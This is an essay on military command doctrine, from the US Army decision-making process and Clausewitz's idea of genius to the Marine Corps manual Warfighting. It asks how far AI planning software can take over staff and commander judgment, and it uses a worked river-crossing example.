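# Command as an art: military doctrine and the prospect of machine planning

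## Commanders, staffs and what planning software does

Military command is the legal authority that one person, the commander, holds over a force, together with the duty to answer for what the force does. The commander of any unit larger than a company, which has about a hundred soldiers, works through a staff of officers who gather information, prepare plans and write orders. In a modern headquarters, the staff does most of the work that goes into a decision.

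Western armed forces teach that command is more an art than a science because it depends more on judgment and experience than on calculation. This idea is much older than the computer. Software has since taken over parts of the staff's work, and the newest kind drafts whole plans. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines one such system, the experimental COA-GPT. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, expects software of this kind to speed up operations and give commanders more plans to choose from, but warns against relying on it too heavily. Any program that produces, compares or revises plans is a machine planner, whether it uses fixed rules, a search through possibilities or a language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text).

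### Who decides and who prepares

The US Army turns a mission into an order by a procedure called the military decision-making process. A flow chart of the process in *Staff Organization and Operations*, a 1997 Army manual that later ones have replaced, marks the commander's decisions. The commander gives the first guidance, approves the wording of the mission, states the intent, chooses the plan and approves the order. The staff prepares the material for each of these. The commander also decides how much of the process to use, and generally takes a larger part when time is short or the staff is inexperienced.

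A course of action is a candidate plan for carrying out the mission. The U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) requires planners to check that each one is feasible with the time, space and resources at hand, acceptable in its balance of risk and gain, suitable to the commander's guidance, clearly different from the other candidates, and complete. Planners draw on running estimates, which are judgments that each staff section continuously updates in its own field. The logistics section's estimate, for example, covers how much fuel the force has and how long it will last.

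The commander's intent is typically a three- to five-sentence statement of the operation's purpose, its key tasks and the situation that should exist at the end. Leaders two levels down should be able to remember it, because they will have to act on it when the plan fails.

### The seven steps

Each step uses the output of the earlier ones, so an early mistake affects every later step. The inputs and outputs below follow the 1997 manual, with abbreviations spelled out.

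| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receipt of mission | An order from the higher headquarters, or a task the commander deduces | Initial guidance; first warning order to subordinate units |
| 2. Mission analysis | The higher order, running estimates, facts and assumptions | Restated mission, commander's intent, planning guidance, second warning order |
| 3. Course of action development | The mission, intent and guidance, plus the enemy's possible courses of action | Candidate plans, each as a written statement and a sketch |
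| 4. Course of action analysis (the war game) | Candidate plans and enemy courses of action | War-game results, tasks for each unit, a list of what the commander most needs to know |
| 5. Course of action comparison | War-game results and criteria for judging them | A decision matrix that scores the candidates |
| 6. Course of action approval | The decision matrix | The chosen plan and a refined intent |
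| 7. Orders production | The chosen plan | The written order |

A rule limits the commander's headquarters to about a third of the available time, leaving two-thirds for subordinate units, which have their own planning to do.

The Army moved this material into a separate planning manual, *Planning and Orders Production* (2022), and the process is still in daily use. In *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, a paper for the Center for Army Lessons Learned, Harrell (2026) calls it the primary planning process for division staffs in large-scale combat. Harrell also reports that the cell that plans a division's more distant operations has nine authorized posts and needs about two days to work through the steps. In exercises, observers typically see the cell go straight from step 3 to selecting targets, skipping the war game. This shortage of people and time is a large part of the case for machine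 planners.

### A river crossing, worked through

A hypothetical brigade has 600 vehicles, 150 tracked and 450 wheeled. At 06:00 on Monday, its division orders it to start crossing a river 60 kilometres away at 18:00 on Tuesday and to hold the far bank so that another brigade can pass through.

The staff has 36 hours from receipt of the mission. It can use a third of that, 12 hours, so the brigade's order must go out by 18:00 on Monday. A machine planner can read the division's order, lay out the timeline and draft the warning order within minutes.

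Mission analysis requires more arithmetic. At 20 kilometres an hour, the first vehicle reaches the river after three hours. If the vehicles keep 100 metres apart on a single road, the column is 60 kilometres long and the last vehicle arrives three hours after the first. If tracked vehicles burn 3 litres a kilometre and wheeled ones half a litre, the approach march takes 40,500 litres, or five tankers holding 9,000 litres each. Software does these sums faster and more reliably than a tired captain, and a language model can also list the tasks that the division's order implies but doesn't state. But the brigade commander has to grasp which purpose in the division's intent matters most, perhaps by asking the division's commander, and then say so. If the division mainly wants the enemy's reserve to move towards the river and away from somewhere else, a slow and visible crossing may serve it better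 than a quick one.

Suppose the engineers have equipment for two bridges, each able to carry 100 vehicles an hour. One course of action is to build a single bridge and keep the second set of equipment safe as a spare. Another is to build both at once. A staff short of time may develop only these two, while a machine planner could generate dozens of variants with different sites, routes and timings.

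In the war game, the staff plays each plan against the enemy's likely actions. In this example, an enemy tank reserve is 40 kilometres from the crossing and moves at 10 kilometres an hour, so it can arrive four hours after the start. The enemy's artillery gets one chance to fire, an hour into the crossing, and putting in the spare bridge takes two hours.

| Plan and event | Vehicles across after 4 hours | Whole brigade across after |
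|---|---|---|
| One bridge, none lost | 400 | 6 hours |
| One bridge, lost and replaced | 200 | 8 hours |
| Two bridges, none lost | 600 | 3 hours |
| Two bridges, one lost | 500 | 5 hours |
| Two bridges, both lost | 200 | No date; no spare remains |

A machine planner can run thousands of such cases where a staff has time for a handful, and it can also compare the options. Let *q* be the chance that the artillery destroys any given bridge, and assume the two sites are far enough apart that the loss of one bridge doesn't affect the other's chance of survival. The average number of vehicles across after four hours is then 400 − 200*q* with one bridge and 600 − 200*q* − 200*q*² with two. The second figure is higher for every value of *q* below 1, so software told to get as many vehicles across as possible by the fourth hour would recommend two bridges even if the artillery was very likely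 to destroy each one.

A commander might still refuse the two-bridge plan. If *q* is 0.3, there is a 9 per cent chance of losing both bridges, which would leave 200 vehicles facing a tank reserve with the river behind them and no way to reinforce them. The one-bridge plan can also have only 200 vehicles across by then, but more keep coming. Software instructed to avoid stranding the lead troops would choose the one-bridge plan, and its arithmetic would be just as sound, but it would be measuring a different outcome. In the Army's procedure, the chief of staff proposes the criteria and their weights, and the commander adjusts them. They do this during mission analysis, before anyone has seen a war-game result, to remove one source of bias.

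A machine planner can recommend a plan at the approval stage, but the commander chooses. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, which can make the commander's approval a formality. Orders production is largely writing and cross-checking, which suits a language model well. Planning also resumes after the order goes out. The Army's current planning manual, as Harrell quotes it, calls an order "an interim product", and if a bridge goes down, the staff will want the tables recalculated at once.

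The U.S. Army drew a line between the two kinds of work in 1997. It put movement rates, fuel consumption and weapons effects in the science of war, because people can measure them. It put the effect of leadership, the complexity of operations and uncertainty about the enemy's intentions in the art. The number *q* doesn't fit neatly on either side, because it depends partly on weapons effects, which a table can supply, and partly on whether the enemy has found the sites and chooses to use ammunition on them.

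Statistics can help somewhat with that second part. Gallitelli cites Christopher Lawrence's database of 752 battles between 1904 and 1991, which supports using force ratios, rates of advance and casualty estimates to judge how battles turn out. Gallitelli objects that such methods rest on past cases and cannot foresee when an enemy will do something unconventional. That is true, but human intelligence officers also learn from past cases, so the objection applies to confident prediction by anyone. Gallitelli's other example, the US count of enemy dead in Vietnam, is a stronger objection to relying on statistics. Units inflated the figures to please their superiors, and even accurate figures would not have measured the enemy's will to continue. A machine planner using such data would have produced precise but worthless plans, as the human planners did.

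### What doctrine is and how far it binds

The statement that command is an art is part of doctrine, the officially approved account of how a force fights. The U.S. Army's *Doctrine Primer* (2019) describes doctrine as "authoritative" but requiring judgment to apply. Each American service writes its own doctrine. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking military officer, is responsible for the doctrine the services share, and NATO issues doctrine for its members' combined operations. In the Army, a doctrine directorate at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, prepares manuals such as the primer, and the Secretary of the Army approves them through a senior civilian official.

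Some doctrine is strictly binding. Soldiers must use the official terms and map symbols, follow fixed formats for reports such as medical evacuation requests, and obey the law of war, which doctrine repeats but did not create. Most of the rest is descriptive, and a commander may depart from it with good reason. The statement "command is an art" is descriptive, so it does not forbid any software or require commanders to ignore calculations.

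Doctrine influences planning software indirectly. The U.S. Army holds that a service's view of war shapes the rest of its manuals, and that armies that see war as mechanical and predictable tend to write doctrine that tries harder to control events than armies that see it as chaotic. A service that believes command is an art will probably buy different software from one that believes command is a set of calculations, and train its officers to use it differently.

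Doctrine also changes, though more slowly than software. The Army's main operations manual went through 22 editions between 1905 and 2019, about one every five years, with gaps ranging from under a year to sixteen years. A change can then take up to five years to reach the whole force. The Army's reasons for revising doctrine include changes in practice and new technology. It puts proposals for fighting 5 to 15 years ahead into separate papers called concepts, which it tests before adopting any. A manual may therefore omit language models only because it is old.

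### Three claims in one phrase

People who call command an art may mean any of three things, and often mean all of them at once.

The claim about ability, that machines cannot do what a good commander does, can be tested by experiment. Researchers can give a staff and a machine planner the same mission, information and deadline, and have experienced officers grade the results without knowing which is which. Fighting the plans out against a live opponent is a harder test, since graders may reward plans that look like the ones they learned to write. A failure counts only against the system in the trial, and new systems appear every few months. Researchers also need to measure how well people plan. *The 7-Step Model*, a 2004 Army monograph by Hammel, weighed the formal process against theories of how experienced people decide by recognizing a situation.

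The claim about authority is that command must belong to a person, however well a machine plans. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) includes this in its definition of command and control, which it ties to "a properly designated commander". No trial of planning software can refute the claim, because it concerns who may order soldiers to risk their lives and who answers for it afterwards. The relevant evidence comes from law, regulations and moral argument. Observation inside headquarters can also show whether commanders exercise this authority in practice or hold it only formally, for example by approving every machine recommendation within seconds.

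The claim about results is that forces relying on human judgment and delegation win more often. The evidence comes from campaign history and large exercises, and it is hard to interpret because armies that delegate more may also differ in training, morale, leadership and supply, all of which Gallitelli lists among the things that decide battles. Past wars were also fought between forces with human staffs, so even a firm finding in favour of delegation would not show how such a force would fare against one whose plans came from a machine.

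The claims can fail separately. A machine planner that beat every human staff would refute the first claim but not the second, and would leave the third in doubt. The doctrine of command as an art may limit what armed forces let machine planners do. Armed forces may instead reinterpret the doctrine so that the machines fit inside it, or rewrite it once machines plan better than human staffs.

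## Clausewitz on genius and judgment, 1800s to 1832

Western armed forces usually trace the view of command as an art to Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831), a Prussian officer who fought in the Napoleonic Wars and spent his later years writing *On War*. His widow, Marie, began publishing the book in 1832, and the US Marine Corps later built much of its manual *Warfighting* on it. Much of what Clausewitz wrote about judgment was a reply to several writers who believed that a general could work out a campaign by geometry, although nobody in his lifetime proposed letting a machine plan one.

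### Bülow's angle and Jomini's principle

The most ambitious of these writers was Dietrich Heinrich von Bülow, who served in the Prussian army for sixteen years. His book *The Spirit of the Modern System of War* (1799) starts from the base, the line of fortresses and depots from which an army draws its supplies. Lines drawn from the two ends of the base to the army's objective meet at an angle. Bülow wanted that angle to be at least 90 degrees, because an enemy would find it hard to get behind an army with so broad a base and cut it off.

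If the objective lies straight ahead of the middle of a base of length *b*, at a distance *d*, the angle is 2 arctan(*b*/(2*d*)), which equals 90 degrees when *d* is half of *b*. By Bülow's rule, a base 100 kilometres long therefore supports an advance of 50 kilometres. At 100 kilometres the angle is about 53 degrees, and the army has gone too far.

In *On War*, Clausewitz criticizes an unnamed "ingenious author", plainly Bülow, for a chain of substitutions. Bülow first used the single word "base" for an army's food, replacements, communications with home and line of retreat. He then let the length of the base stand for the base, and finally the angle for the length. Each substitution left something out, so two armies at the same angle could be in very different positions, one among full barns and good roads and the other in a marsh. Clausewitz kept the idea of a base, which he thought strategy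 needed, but rejected the angle. Software that judged the river crossing only by the number of vehicles across would repeat Bülow's mistake.

Antoine-Henri Jomini, a Swiss officer who served Napoleon and then Russia, taught that a general should bring the mass of an army against the decisive point. He favoured interior lines, meaning a position between separated enemy forces. Suppose an army of 60,000 stands midway between two enemy forces of 40,000 each that are four days' march apart. It can reach either force in two days, while the other needs four days to come to the rescue. The army therefore has two days to fight at odds of three to two in its favour.

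Clausewitz agreed with this theory that combat is important, but he thought it as one-sided as Bülow's. The example works only if the first enemy force stands and fights. If it retreats for two days, the army in the middle has gained little and now has an enemy behind it. In *The Clausewitz Problem* (2009), Sumida finds a larger objection in *On War*: even a crushing victory may not end a war if the defeated people are willing to carry on as guerrillas. Concentrating force helps win battles, but the outcome of such a war depends more on which side is more determined.

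Clausewitz wrote that geometry governs almost everything in fortification and is the basis of elementary tactics, the drill of moving troops about. But he objected to using it to direct a war.

### The qualities that make up genius

In the third chapter of the first book of On War, Clausewitz argues that a commander needs genius, by which he means a very high mental capacity for a particular kind of work. Military genius combines several qualities. One may dominate, but none may work against the others. He derives these qualities from four conditions of war: danger, physical effort, uncertainty and chance.

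Danger requires courage. Some people have it because nature or habit has made them indifferent to death, and others because they are moved by pride or patriotism. The first kind is more dependable, but the second often achieves more. Physical effort requires toughness. Courage, toughness and ordinary good sense are enough to make a useful soldier, but uncertainty requires much more. Clausewitz estimated that three-quarters of the things on which action in war depends are more or less hidden, and chance keeps upsetting what the commander thought was settled. New facts arrive a few at a time. They more often make the commander hesitate than abandon the plan, so learning more can leave the commander less sure.

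One of the two qualities that get a commander through this is coup d'oeil, French for "glance". Soldiers first used the term for judging distance and time by eye, a skill that mattered most to cavalry, and later extended it to any sound decision made in the moment. Clausewitz drops the reference to eyesight and defines it as quickly discovering a truth that an ordinary mind would miss or see only after long study.

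The other is determination ("resolution" in the older English translation), the courage to act on what one has glimpsed. It is courage in the face of responsibility, whether to a superior or to one's own conscience, and physical bravery does not guarantee it. Clausewitz classes it as a feeling, since very clever people often lack it. But he thinks only an intelligent person can have it, because one must first recognize the need to take a risk, and the fear of wavering must then overcome every other fear. Someone who acts quickly without thinking therefore shows no determination, because they had no doubts to overcome. Clausewitz also knew of officers who showed great determination in junior posts but lost it on promotion, once they could see the consequences of a wrong decision.

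Presence of mind is closely related to both. It is the ability to respond promptly to the unexpected. A remedy that would seem ordinary after a day's reflection deserves admiration if it comes at once.

Clausewitz then turns to the will. He argues that the enemy's resistance affects a commander-in-chief mostly through the commander's own troops. While they fight with spirit, the commander needs little force of will. When they tire and losses mount, the army starts to resist, and the commander has to restore a sense of purpose in thousands of exhausted people. This takes firmness against a single shock and staunchness against repeated ones. It also takes strength of mind, the ability to keep one's judgment amid violent emotion, as a compass needle keeps its bearing on a ship in a storm.

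For Clausewitz, strength of character means holding to a conviction. Because impressions on the battlefield are vivid and unreliable, he advises commanders in doubtful cases to keep to their first opinion until a clear conviction forces them to drop it. He admits that strength of character is often hard to tell apart in practice from obstinacy, which he describes as resisting a better judgment out of dislike of being contradicted.

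Clausewitz holds that genius at the highest rank includes an understanding of policy, since a general directing a whole war must also be a statesman. He does not consider Charles XII of Sweden a great genius, because Charles won battles but could not make them serve a wiser purpose. He also insists that insight alone would achieve little: "Truth alone is but a weak motive of action with men". He thinks a searching mind is closer to military genius than an inventive one, and a cool head closer than a fiery one.

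A commander needs these qualities largely to overcome friction, Clausewitz's word for everything that makes simple things hard in war. He points out that a battalion consists of individuals, and that the least important of them can delay it. Rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one. Officers with enough experience of this develop what he calls tact of judgment, a practised feel for what will and won't work. He doubts that anyone can get it from books, and he compares the good theorist to a swimming teacher who demonstrates the strokes on dry land.

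A machine planner can handle part of this. Given enough records of road marches in the rain, software can estimate how often a column arrives late and by how much, and build that into a timetable. Neither software nor a general can predict which lorry will break down on the bridge, but an experienced general leaves room for a breakdown without being told.

### Why rules fail and what theory is for

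In the second book, Clausewitz gives three reasons why no system of rules can tell a commander what to do.

People in war act from fear, hatred, ambition and courage, which affect each person differently. The enemy also reacts, and a theory can deal only with classes of cases, not with the reaction to a particular move on a particular day. Finally, commanders plan with bad information, in a kind of twilight that makes things look larger or stranger than they are. Bülow and the others had looked for fixed quantities where everything varies, considered only material things, and studied only one side's activity.

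Clausewitz thought that feelings could be studied. Everyone knows what a surprise or an attack from behind does to troops, he wrote, and everyone thinks less of an enemy who has turned his back. He argued that experience had established such effects so firmly that a theory had to count them as real quantities, though Bülow's geometry left them out. A program that learns from many past cases can pick up such regularities without anyone writing a rule for them.

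Clausewitz also thought that war is harder to reduce to theory at higher ranks, because a junior officer deals with fewer things and can see most of them. It is also harder when the question concerns effects on the will rather than physical effects. He therefore considered tactics easier to reduce to theory than strategy. If he was right, machine planners should do well first at low levels of command and on material questions, and should be worst at judging how a victory will affect an enemy government.

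Clausewitz held that genius begins where the old rules fail. He pitied the soldier who had to crawl about among rules that were no good for genius, and wrote that "What genius does must be the best of all rules". The theorist's job is to show how and why this is so. He thought a commander should study theory in advance and leave it behind when commanding, as a grown pupil leaves a tutor. By then the knowledge must have become part of the commander. An architect can calculate the strength of a pier with a formula from a book and forget the proof, but a commander may have to decide at any moment and can't stop to look things up.

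That last argument depends on people being slow to look things up. Clausewitz wanted commanders to be able to calculate exactly how long a column takes to march, and he listed this among the things that no apparatus of formulas could supply. Planning software now does the calculation in seconds. The same is not true of judging people, which is also on his list. He wanted commanders to know the character, habits and weaknesses of their troops.

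Sumida, a historian at the University of Maryland, reads the whole of *On War* as a method for training commanders. Prussia had lost disastrously to Napoleon in 1806 under inexperienced generals, and Clausewitz had seen intuition improve with experience during the wars that followed. The problem was how to give officers experience in peacetime. On Sumida's account, the officer re-enacts a real decision from the past. The historical record supplies the facts, and theory guides the officer's guesses about what the record leaves out, such as what the general feared, what the reports had got wrong and what the troops could still do. This gives the officer a synthetic experience, and reflecting on it improves his judgment. The aim is to understand why the decision was hard rather than to judge whether it was right.

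Re-enactment of this kind somewhat resembles training a learning system on past cases. But Clausewitz warned that generals often forget the doubts and arguments that came before a great decision, or conceal them for political reasons. A language model trained on published histories therefore learns mostly from accounts that leave these out. Human students read the same accounts, but they can fill the gaps from their own experience of fear and confusion. Engineers could generate more practice cases in simulation, but on Sumida's reading Clausewitz also distrusted invented cases, because their conditions are likely to be unrealistic.

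Scholars disagree about how far genius is free of rules. Sumida holds that Clausewitz rejected both rules and looser prescriptive principles as a basis for command. Clifford Rogers disputed this in the *Journal of Military History* in 2002. Rapin (2024), in *Clausewitzian Coup d'Oeil*, thinks the two were partly arguing about the word "rule". Rapin argues that what Rogers called rules were general propositions, such as Clausewitz's claim that defence is the stronger form of war. Such propositions describe how wars tend to go, so a commander cannot obey or disobey them.

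One rule in *On War* is that a commander should attack with fresh energy when the enemy starts to withdraw his guns, because the withdrawal shows that the enemy means to break off the fight. A gifted general may ignore this rule and let the enemy leave, since not every war aims at the enemy's destruction. Rapin concludes that such rules hold only under certain conditions and that genius lies partly in seeing when they don't apply. He also notes that Clausewitz never describes genius as breaking the laws of probability.

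Rapin's solution seems right, and it limits what readers can conclude about machines from *On War*. A planner that applied the rule about guns every time would fail Clausewitz's test, but that objection would not apply to a planner that could work out what the rule was for and drop it when the commander's purpose was different.

### Neither art nor science

*On War* contains a short chapter on whether war is an art or a science. Clausewitz writes that a science aims at knowledge and an art aims at making or doing something, though the two always mix. Even a mathematician uses symbols with skill, and even perception involves judgment. Clausewitz says art begins where judgment begins, so "art of war" is a better phrase than "science of war". Armies that quote this first answer tend to leave out how the chapter ends.

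Clausewitz then rejects both. An engineer works on lifeless matter, and a painter or poet works on human feelings, which are alive but passive. In war, the opponent is alive and fights back. He therefore places war in social life, as a conflict of great interests that people settle by bloodshed. He considers it similar to commerce and even closer to politics.

Clausewitz's argument that the enemy reacts is a stronger objection to Bülow than the claim that war is an art, but it applies equally to human and mechanical planners that treat the enemy as a fixed obstacle. A planner that allows for the enemy's reactions and revises its plan in response escapes the objection, at least in principle. Software has traded against other software in financial markets for decades, and each program has to cope with rivals that react to it.

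Some later writers put more emphasis on the word "human". Alloui-Cros argued that AI does not change the nature of war as Clausewitz described it, partly because war is a human activity and partly because AI is only a tool that cannot make complex decisions. A reply in Military Strategy Magazine accepted that he was probably right about the systems available at the time, but disputed the wider conclusion. Better software can make his claim about complex decisions false, but people could still fight wars for human reasons even if software planned their battles.

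### Whether a machine could have coup d'oeil

Clausewitz defines coup d'oeil as quickly finding a truth that others find slowly or not at all, which leaves open how someone finds it. He even describes genius as performing a higher calculation at lightning speed and only half consciously. He agrees with Napoleon that many of a general's decisions would make problems worthy of Newton or Euler. On this account, commanders need intuition partly because nobody can do the calculations in time. A machine that reliably found the right course of action within seconds would seem to meet his definition.

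Rapin sets a higher standard for coup d'oeil. The term appears only three times in *On War*, always in the chapter on genius, and Rapin separates it from the tact of judgment that comes with practice. Most generals have some tact, which lets them get things more or less right. Coup d'oeil is the extraordinary form, and Clausewitz wrote in a late note that the great generals always hit the mark. Rapin also places it where strategy meets policy rather than on the battlefield. Its two models are therefore Frederick the Great and Napoleon, who both ruled the states whose armies they led. In Rapin's view, practice may bring an ordinary officer closer to coup d'oeil, but never all the way.

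Some generals who meet a standard of always being right will have been lucky. If a thousand generals each make five decisions at even odds, about thirty-one will get all five right by chance. Clausewitz saw part of this problem, writing that an average mind may hit on the truth by accident and that "it is the average result which indicates the existence of military genius". By that measure, a machine is easier to assess than a general, because researchers can test it in thousands of different situations. But those situations will be simulated, and few can include the politics that Rapin thinks essential.

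In January 2021, Lieutenant General Michael Groen of the US Marine Corps, then director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, explained coup d'oeil more plainly to the news site Breaking Defense. He said it comes from knowing one's own capabilities and the enemy's, and simulating in the mind what will happen "if I move left" or "if I move right". AI could do all of that, he said, although "It's not going to turn everybody into a Napoleon." At the time, analysts in tents watched drone video and reported what they saw by telephone and chat, so an answer could be out of date when it reached the commander. A large headquarters was also an easy target for missiles. Groen had in mind software that would gather the reports and show one commander the whole battle, as Napoleon had once seen it from a hilltop.

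His view predates language models that can draft a plan, and it has held up in one respect, since machines can now do more of this work than he described. The best reply to it comes from Clausewitz's point about the enemy's reaction. To simulate a move to the left, a program needs an assumption about what the enemy will do next, which is what the commander most wants to know. Running the simulation ten thousand times evens out the effects of chance but does not correct a wrong assumption. If every run has the enemy's tank reserve heading for the river, but its commander has decided to stay put, the runs will produce consistent but misleading results.

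Rapin also replies that the hilltop view is the older, visual kind of coup d'oeil, which Clausewitz was trying to get away from, and that systems built to reduce the fog of war may increase it. An enemy who knows that software is analyzing the battlefield has good reason to feed it false information.

The replies show that fast simulation isn't enough for coup d'oeil, but not that people do better. A general imagining the same move also relies on a picture of the enemy, usually a less detailed one, and can be just as wrong about it. Trials are needed to find out whether machines or experienced officers are better at guessing how an enemy will react, since *On War* cannot settle it.

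### Fear, doubt and responsibility

Determination is harder to attribute to a machine, because Clausewitz defines it by what happens inside a person, the relief of "the torments of doubt". A program can represent doubt as a probability, and a designer can set it to stop gathering information and act once the harm from further delay would exceed the likely benefit. The program then does what a determined commander does, but without any torment. By Clausewitz's definition, neither the program nor a hussar who charges without thinking has shown determination.

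Determination helps people overcome the tendency to freeze under responsibility, so a machine planner that doesn't freeze may not need it. Clausewitz came close to this idea when he discussed phlegmatic people, who are hard to upset. He did not credit them with strength of mind, since they have no strong feelings to master, but he allowed that their constant calm gives them a certain aptitude for war. He added that they often lack a motive to act. For a machine planner, whoever sets the objective supplies that motive.

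Fear can also be useful. Clausewitz observed that commanders feel the danger to the people entrusted to them, and that responsibility makes this feeling many times stronger. It gives a commander a reason to reconsider a plan that could strand the lead troops, whereas software accounts for that loss only if someone has included it in its instructions. If that person has done the job well, the machine's lack of fear need not cause harm, but the person then needs some of the moral courage that the machine does without.

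Strength of character raises a more practical difficulty. A planner that recalculates whenever a report comes in may recommend a new plan every ten minutes. Even if each plan were the best one given the latest information, the force would become disorganized, because every change of orders has to reach tired people who have begun to carry out the last one. Engineers can deal with this by penalizing changes of plan in the planner's calculations. That would reproduce Clausewitz's advice to keep to the first opinion in doubtful cases, although he gave it because he feared that vivid impressions would mislead the commander.

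A machine planner plainly does not provide a commander's effect on other people. Clausewitz thought a general's heaviest burden was an army losing heart. Troops might willingly follow a machine's good plan while things were going well, but Clausewitz gives no reason to expect that a machine could steady them when things went badly, and a person would have to stand in front of them.

That person would also have to decide whether to trust the machine. In *On War*, the faint light that a commander has to follow comes from the commander's own mind. When it comes from software, the commander may be unable to check the reasoning in time, and has to judge whether the machine is right today rather than whether the plan is right. Accepting or overruling the recommendation takes determination if the commander has real doubts about it, but accepting it out of habit does not. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat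 (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, fear that such habits will erode coup d'oeil.

*On War* offers less support for the claim that command must belong to a person. Clausewitz assumed that commanders were human and treated responsibility as a mental burden that good commanders learn to bear. He did not argue that only someone who can bear it may rightly give orders. Officers who want to make that argument can use his description of the burden, but they need a moral or legal premise from another source.

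## The Marine Corps manual Warfighting, 1989 to 2018

In March 1989, the US Marine Corps issued *Warfighting*, also known by its series number, FMFM 1. The manual has fewer than ninety small pages, contains no procedures, and takes much of its account of war from Clausewitz. General Alfred Gray, then the Commandant, or head of the service, wanted it to set out his own philosophy of fighting, and he told every officer to read and reread it. A revised *Warfighting*, numbered MCDP 1, replaced it in 1997.

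### Why Gray wanted a new manual

The U.S. Marine Corps later traced the book to a reform movement of soldiers and civilians who were trying to come to terms with defeat in Vietnam, the Soviet threat and new military technology. The reason given in the manual itself is narrower. With a few exceptions, Americans had fought by attrition, wearing the enemy down with superior firepower. This had generally worked because the United States and its allies had far more troops and better equipment. Marines could no longer count on those advantages. They might land far from home with little support and have to beat a larger enemy quickly.

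Gray's answer was maneuver warfare, which aims to break the enemy's cohesion, its ability to fight as a coordinated whole, through rapid and unexpected actions instead of destroying its forces piece by piece. Attackers avoid strong points and push through gaps. If the unit making the main attack runs into a strong position and a neighbouring unit finds a gap, the commander switches support to the neighbour. In one of the manual's examples, infantry break through while aircraft threaten the roads behind the front. The enemy's reserve can use the roads and risk air attack, or avoid them and arrive too late.

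Gaps close quickly, so people on the spot have to act on the commander's intent without asking permission. Suppose a unit is ordered to hold a bridge to stop the enemy from escaping across a river. If the enemy starts crossing at a ford instead, the unit can leave the bridge and go to the ford.

The U.S. Marine Corps adopted Clausewitz's ideas of friction, the clash of wills and the subordination of war to policy. But he wanted to strike hardest at the enemy's "center of gravity", where forces were most concentrated, while the Marines preferred to hit weak points.

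The Marine Corps acknowledged that maneuver can achieve far more than the effort put into it, but that a force that does it badly is more likely to meet with catastrophe. The historical examples in the 1997 edition don't show that maneuver wins more often. The attrition list includes Eisenhower's successful advance across Europe after Normandy, and the maneuver list includes the failed Allied landing at Anzio in 1944. Gray's case for maneuver applied to a force that expected to be outnumbered. A force with more of everything would have less reason to take the risk.

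The Marine Corps' suspicion of calculation also comes partly from its choice of maneuver over attrition. In 1989, it described attrition as a "methodical, almost scientific, approach to war", with progress measured in body counts and captured ground. This linked science to the style the Marines were giving up. Software that only counts destroyed targets fits this description of attrition, but a machine planner that looked for gaps in the enemy's line would be using calculation for maneuver.

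### Boyd's cycle

Maneuver warfare's emphasis on speed comes from an idea that John Boyd, a retired Air Force colonel, set out in a lecture called "The Patterns of Conflict". Boyd held that each side in a fight repeats four steps. It observes the situation, orients itself by working out what the observations mean, decides what to do, and acts. The action changes the situation, so the cycle starts again. According to Boyd, the side that consistently completes the cycle faster gains an advantage that grows with each cycle, until events overwhelm the slower side.

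Suppose a staff takes six hours to complete the cycle and its opponent takes two. Every action the staff takes rests on observations that are six hours old, and the opponent acts three times in the same period. A day later, the staff's information is still only six hours old, so the difference in speed alone does not produce the growing advantage that Boyd described. The advantage could grow if the staff tried to answer each enemy move in turn, which would leave it two moves further behind after every cycle, or if confusion slowed it down, so that six hours became eight and then ten. Both are plausible with tired people. A machine planner that started afresh from the latest reports would avoid both problems, as would a disciplined staff.

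Nothing in the cycle requires a person to do the orienting or deciding. The U.S. Marine Corps also teaches that a good plan now is better than a perfect one next week, which favours a fast planner. But faster planning shortens only part of the cycle. If the staff spends one of its six hours collecting reports, two planning, and three passing on orders and moving troops, a machine planner that took no time would cut the cycle to four hours, still twice as long as the opponent's.

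People can save time by preparing and training together. Under the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps Planning Process* (2026), a Marine expeditionary unit can begin a new task within six hours because it has planned and rehearsed likely missions before leaving home. The Marine Corps also adopted Boyd's idea of implicit communication, in which people who have trained together understand one another from a few words or a tone of voice. It considers this faster than detailed instructions. A machine planner that produced long written orders could therefore slow a force down, even if it wrote them quickly.

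### What changed in 1997

General Charles Krulak, the Commandant who issued the second edition, wanted more emphasis on war's complexity and unpredictability. He also wanted a definition of war that covered armed groups other than states. Several of the changes are relevant to machine planning.

| Subject | 1989 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Nobody can eliminate it | Nobody can eliminate it "or even come close" |
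| Complexity | No separate discussion | Each side is a system of many parts, and small causes can have decisive effects |
| Art and science | War is ultimately an art | Art and science both fall short of explaining war |
| The human dimension | Technology will not "overcome" it | Technology will not "diminish" it |
| Control of subordinates | Equipment that permits "overcontrol" is unjustifiable | Leaders need discipline in using information technology |
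| Center of gravity | A critical vulnerability | A source of strength, which attackers reach through a vulnerability |

The change from "overcome" to "diminish" strengthened the claim. Machines could take over much of war without overcoming its human side, but the 1997 wording, that no "technological development or scientific calculation will diminish the human dimension", rules out even a partial reduction. The idea was not entirely new, since the Marine Corps had already written in a later chapter of the 1989 edition that technology could not reduce the human dimension. The Marine Corps became less strict about equipment, however. It dropped its flat rejection of anything that allowed overcontrol, and it warned against failing to make full use of technology as well as relying on it too much.

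The passage on art and science moved closer to Clausewitz, who had concluded that war is neither. The U.S. Marine Corps now classed as science whatever follows directly from the laws of nature, such as ballistics and rates of movement. It defined art as the creative and intuitive use of that knowledge, so art includes the science. But it concluded that the essential "dynamic" of war is competition between human beings, in which perseverance and boldness matter in ways that neither art nor science explains.

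Readers can still take the older lesson from the current manual. In the essay *Threats Defeated Through Doctrine*, Davila, a serving Marine, praises the manual for treating war as both an art and a science, but also quotes the sentence that places human will above both. The plain statement that war is an art is in the 1989 edition, which is no longer in force.

### The argument from unpredictability

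The U.S. Marine Corps gives several reasons why nobody can predict the course of a war. Clausewitz had already given two of them, bad information and chance. The Marine Corps adds that each situation is unique and needs an original solution. War is also nonlinear, meaning that effects can be out of proportion to their causes, so the actions of a few individuals may decide a battle. Enemy actions that seem improbable often have the greatest impact.

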